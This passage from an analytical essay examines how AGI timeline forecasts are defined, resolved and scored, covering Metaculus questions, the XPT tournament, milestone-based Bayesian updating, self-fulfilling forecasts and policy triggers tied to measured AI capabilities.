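| Knowledge | 90% on multiple-choice questions that need common sense | 90% on average, and at least 75% in every subject, on a broad exam |
| Technical skill | 75th percentile on SAT mathematics, from pictures of the pages | 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
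| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours of play | Assemble a model Ferrari from instructions, using robotic hands or similar |
| Median forecast | September 2027 | April 2030 |

Metaculus's strong question sets exact pass marks, but a vote may still decide it. The question will be settled by whichever comes first: a demonstration of all four abilities, a credible statement from the developer that its system has them, or a majority vote by the question's author, Matthew Barnett (2020), and two AI experts he chooses.

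In October 2025 the medians were October 2033 for the strong version and August 2027 for the weak one. The strong date has since moved three and a half years earlier, while the weak date has moved 19 days later. A year of rapid progress should have affected both. The weak date likely didn't move earlier because one of the weak version's tests is the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest last held in 2019. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* calls this the hardest of the tests because it is the only one with an opponent. A model that can do research mathematics can obviously pass the SAT, but because nobody runs the Loebner contest any more, someone has to decide what would be an acceptable substitute.

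In 2021 Metaculus posed a related question, asking when an AI would win the contest's silver medal. The median forecast was July 2031, but the site eventually resolved the question as "Ambiguous".

The medians also look odd when combined. Metaculus forecasters expect superintelligence about 28 months after weakly general AI, which gives January 2030. On the same page, the strong version of general AI had a median of November 2030. Superintelligence would then arrive ten months before an AI that can build a model car. Medians don't strictly add up, and only 357 people answered the question about superintelligence, so perhaps nobody believes this. But it could be true, because an AI might outthink everyone before anyone gave it the hands to build a model car.

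### Exact tests and loose ones

None of the tests in the table involves doing a job. A system could pass them all and still be unable to run a school, so the strong question might resolve without the kind of AI its author had in mind. Traders in Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* put the chance of this at 76% in April 2026. But the market was tiny, and its creator will settle it by whether he or she feels comfortable calling the system AGI, which is a very loose criterion.

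The 2022 forecasting tournament gives better evidence. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that superforecasters expected "advanced AI" by 2060. To qualify, an AI had to pass the tests in Metaculus's strong version, with the video game Montezuma's Revenge in place of the model car. In a follow-up survey, the superforecasters gave only a 13% chance that by 2070 cheap AI would be able to substitute fully for human labor or have a comparable economic effect. They seem to have expected a machine to pass these specific tests long before it could do everyone's work.

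Forecasters can avoid this problem by relying on human judgment. The tournament also asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote the book *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI exists. Bostrom could decide that a system which had merely learned to pass tests didn't qualify. But the forecast then depends partly on how Bostrom judges AI, as well as on what AI can do.

| Group | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | AGI by 2070, asked directly |
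|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% | 13% |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% | 25% |
| AI experts | 9% | 46% | 87% | 20% |

Superforecasters thought it more likely that Bostrom would say by 2050 that AGI exists than that AGI would actually exist by 2070. They may have expected him to use a lower standard than the survey's, but Hadshar also notes that their answers look inconsistent. Only five AI experts answered the question about Bostrom. A question like this also needs a rule for what happens if the judge dies before the deadline, since Bostrom was born in 1973.

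LEAP replaces the single judge with a majority vote of its panel. The Forecasting Research Institute constrains the vote by giving the panelists a written definition. But there is no test for whether a system beats good professionals in every occupation, and a panel with a few different members could resolve the question in a different year.

The loosest forecast is in *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), from State of AI Report, an annual review of the field by investors and researchers. The whole prediction is "AGI 2027," with no definition of AGI and no named judge. The report has graded 69 of its earlier predictions as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% if a partial hit counts as half. Many of the partial hits come from loose wording. For example, the report predicted that AI agents would make a "meaningful" scientific discovery. Several groups reported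 discoveries, but people disagreed about whether they were significant. The prediction that the chip equipment maker ASML would be worth $500 billion, however, was clearly wrong, because the company was worth about $165 billion.

A more important forecast will soon have the same problem. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to devise a way of checking this forecast before assessing it. The wording allows Anthropic to cite the Riemann hypothesis in the forecast's favor now, and a critic to cite biology, or Epoch AI's finding that no model met its standard for employees, against it.

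Precise forecasting questions take a lot of work to write, and they go out of date. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, suggests asking several overlapping questions and combining them into an index, an approach from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. If one test turns out to be too easy and another ends because its contest is discontinued, the rest are still informative. The drawbacks are the extra cost and the boredom of forecasting ten versions of the same question.

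The tournament's organisers also used reciprocal scoring to reward forecasts for 2100 without waiting until then. Forecasters score well if they correctly predict what another group of skilled forecasters will say. This works as long as the best guess about the other group's answer is the truth, but it penalises forecasters who notice a mistake the others share and answer differently.

### What can a milestone tell us?

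An earlier event can count as evidence even if it doesn't settle the question. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance that AI will outsmart humans at virtually everything by 2050. A milestone, such as AI running a profitable company alone by 2030, has chance *a* of happening if the claim is true and chance *b* if it is false. If the milestone happens, Bayes' rule gives the new chance of the claim:

new chance = 0.3a / (0.3a + 0.7b)

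With *a* at 80% and *b* at 50%, the result is 0.24 / 0.59, or 41%. With *b* at only 10%, it is 0.24 / 0.31, or 77%. The milestone is equally likely in both cases if the claim is true, but it is stronger evidence in the second because it would be much less likely if the claim were false.

| Chance if claim is true | Chance if claim is false | Estimate if milestone happens | Estimate if it doesn't |
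|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 41% | 15% |
| 80% | 10% | 77% | 9% |
| 80% | 80% | 30% | 30% |

Someone who would raise their estimate if a milestone arrives must lower it if the date passes without one, as the last column shows. In every row, the possible new estimates, weighted by how likely they are, average to the original 30%, so nobody should expect the news to raise or lower their estimate on average.

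Two people who both start at 30% can therefore end up at 41% and 77% after reading the same headline. Something like this happened in September 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, greeted it with "Welcome to the AGI era". Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called its results on the ARC-AGI puzzles impressive but no proof of AGI, and suspected it would do best in areas where a computer can check the answer. On that view a high score was likely whether or not AGI is close, which puts Marcus near the bottom row of the table. The score was also open to dispute, because Astra got only 63% on ARC-AGI-3 without the adapter that preserved its reasoning. The answer to a question about whether AI would pass 90% would therefore have depended on which set-up counted.

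People can easily decide after an event that they had expected it all along. To prevent this, they need to say beforehand which milestones would change their minds, but they rarely do. One exception is *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay published in Asterisk in November 2025 by writers of the AI 2027 scenario about superhuman AI and the two leading advocates of slow change.

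| Event | *AI 2027* writers | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| AI beats experts on the main 2025 benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | Possible | Possible |
| AI still can't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029 | Wouldn't be very surprised | Wouldn't be very surprised |
| AI able to do virtually everything as well as top humans is built and in use within a decade | More likely than not | Their view would have failed |
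| AI improves itself in a rapid loop | Expect it | Their whole thesis would be more likely to be wrong |

Only the last two events would separate the camps. One is nearly the claim itself, so it would give little advance warning. The other is self-improvement, which is why METR's findings at Anthropic matter so much to this argument. Some of the essay's writers had met at a workshop in July 2025 to look for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. They said they were working on measures that would distinguish their two futures sooner.

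Both camps also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Less than a year after they made that prediction, OpenAI's agents settled the Navier–Stokes problem. The writers may not have counted mathematics as science, but the result surely surprised both camps. It could still be evidence for one camp over the other. If the first camp had given it a 20% chance and the second 5%, it would favour the first by four to one.

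Marcus has agreed on another list of tasks with Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI. In *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, Marcus judged that no system had solved more than four of them by the end of 2025, "or maybe any". So the score could have been anywhere from zero to four, even though they had chosen the tasks together.

### When the forecast changes the outcome

AI forecasts can affect what they predict, because their readers include people who build, fund and regulate AI. *AI 2027* reached millions of people, including US Vice President JD Vance, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Metaculus lists "The Act of forecasting changes the forecast itself" among the key factors in its strong question. It also lists the AI Futures Project's November update, so people are using one forecast as evidence for another.

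Moore's law is the classic example of a forecast that helped bring about its own success. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a computer chip would keep doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. Chip companies and their suppliers came to treat the forecast as a schedule. From the 1990s they published joint roadmaps of what each part of the industry had to deliver, and by when, to keep up. A supplier that expected everyone else to be ready on time had good reason to be ready too. The prediction held for decades, but nobody can say how much of that was due to foresight rather than coordination.

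Forecasts of AGI could speed its arrival by attracting investment. A company that expects AGI in five years will spend more on it than one that expects it in fifty, and that spending brings AGI closer. Sarma and colleagues count investment among the inputs with predictive value because investors stand to lose money if they are wrong. That is reasonable, but if the investors got their dates from published forecasts, their investment isn't independent support for those forecasts.

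Warnings about AI can also speed up its development. Sempere quotes a 2023 post in which Sam Altman said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. Altman credited him with getting people interested in AGI and helping DeepMind find funding. Altman may have been needling a critic, but someone who says a technology could take over the world is also saying that it would be powerful.

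Suppose that when forecasters announce that AGI will arrive in *F* years, investors' response makes it arrive in 6 + 0.4*F* years. If they announce 20 years, it arrives in 14. If they then revise the forecast to 14, it arrives in 11.6. The only forecast that comes true is 10 years, and repeated revisions lead towards it.

Now suppose that early dates cause alarm and late ones complacency, so that a forecast of F years leads to AGI in 25 − 1.5F years. Ten is again the only forecast that comes true, but correcting the forecast no longer helps. A forecast of 8 years leads to restrictions that delay AGI to 13. If the forecast is then corrected to 13, people relax and AGI arrives in 5.5. Each correction misses by more than the last. Real reactions are weaker and slower than this, but the example shows how a forecaster could understand the technology perfectly and still get the date wrong.

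### Forecasts that assume nobody steps in

Alarmed people have already demanded such restrictions, including the signers of the Statement on Superintelligence, who want a prohibition. Forecasters who want to predict the technology but not the politics therefore add a condition, as the AI Futures Project does when it gives its dates "absent" a deliberate slowdown. The condition also helps governments, because a minister deciding whether to slow AI down needs to know what would happen otherwise, and can't learn that from a forecast that already includes the minister's decision.

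People can easily drop a forecast's condition when they repeat it. The team that expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 also published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which superintelligence arrives in 2040 after the United States and China agree to a verified ban on runaway self-improvement. A reader who saw only the two years might think the team had changed its mind, but 2040 is the date under the plan the team recommends, and the 2027 forecast is for a world without one.

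If governments slow AI down, the earlier forecast is neither right nor wrong, because its condition was never met. Sempere concludes that a forecast of what happens if nobody takes any measures can't be resolved. This is slightly too strong, because it can be resolved if nobody takes any. Even then, the score can mislead. Suppose that, without intervention, AI would outsmart humans by 2035 in 70 out of 100 possible futures. Governments foresee this and prevent it in half of those 70, and they don't intervene in the other 30 futures. AI then outsmarts humans in 35 of the 65 futures without intervention, or 54%. A forecaster who said "70% if nobody intervenes" was right about what AI would do if left alone, but will look overconfident on average, because governments intervened only in futures where AI would have succeeded.

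People can also disagree about whether the condition was met. A treaty that halts training for five years is clearly a deliberate slowdown, but it is unclear whether a licensing law that delays each new model by two months counts as one. A forecaster whose date has just passed will be tempted to say that it does.

### How can anyone decide without a date?

Governments and companies have to make decisions about AI before anyone can score these forecasts. In a review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to build scenarios instead of planning around one date. A venture capitalist and a security official can accept the same forecast and reasonably act differently, because they have different things to lose. Preparing for the harder scenarios also tends to produce tools that are useful in the easier ones.

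The review's most practical suggestion is to match each decision to the evidence it needs. Support for innovation can continue whatever people believe about timelines. Help for workers can follow observed changes in jobs and productivity. Safety and security measures have to come sooner, when tests show that AI can upset an existing balance, such as the one between hackers and defenders. For the largest changes, planners would agree on triggers in advance. Sarma and colleagues suggest acting when AI can complete weeks-long software projects or when it has substantially automated more than half of AI research.

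They also want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how the expected date would change under a different investment policy or a diplomatic agreement. An official who hears only that an event has a 20% chance doesn't learn whether any available action would change that. But conditional forecasts are hard to check, as "absent a slowdown" forecasts are. If a government asks about three policies and adopts one, it will never find out how good the forecasts for the other two were.

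A trigger works only if people can tell when it has been met and have time to respond. Outsiders can't measure how much AI research a company has automated, and Sarma and colleagues admit that companies may be reluctant to report it. Time is a problem even when the measurements are public. Suppose a government will pass a law once AI can complete two-week software tasks 80% of the time, and that passing the law takes 18 months. If the length of the tasks AI can complete that reliably doubles every seven months, it will have reached about 12 weeks when the law takes effect. If it doubles every four months, it will have reached about 45 weeks.

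To have the law in force by the time AI's horizon reaches 80 hours, the government would have to start 18 months earlier. At the faster rate, the horizon would then be about 3.5 hours. METR's best measurement in May 2026 was 3.1 hours.

Sarma and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Some credible forecasters expect AGI within one to four years, and if they are right, it may arrive before much of the preparation that the review describes can be completed. Yearly assessments would be too slow, so Sarma and colleagues recommend tracking many indicators continuously, somewhat as financial traders do. They treat the possibility of a short timeline as a reason for urgency, but that doesn't help a government choose which measures to rush, and a law written in a hurry for the wrong scenario could be hard to undo.

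Some steps are worth taking whichever date is right. A joint essay by the *AI 2027* team and advocates of slow change recommends that developers be required to disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors examine AI systems during training as well as afterwards, and that governments have their own technical experts. Somebody outside the companies would then at least know when AI had reached a trigger.
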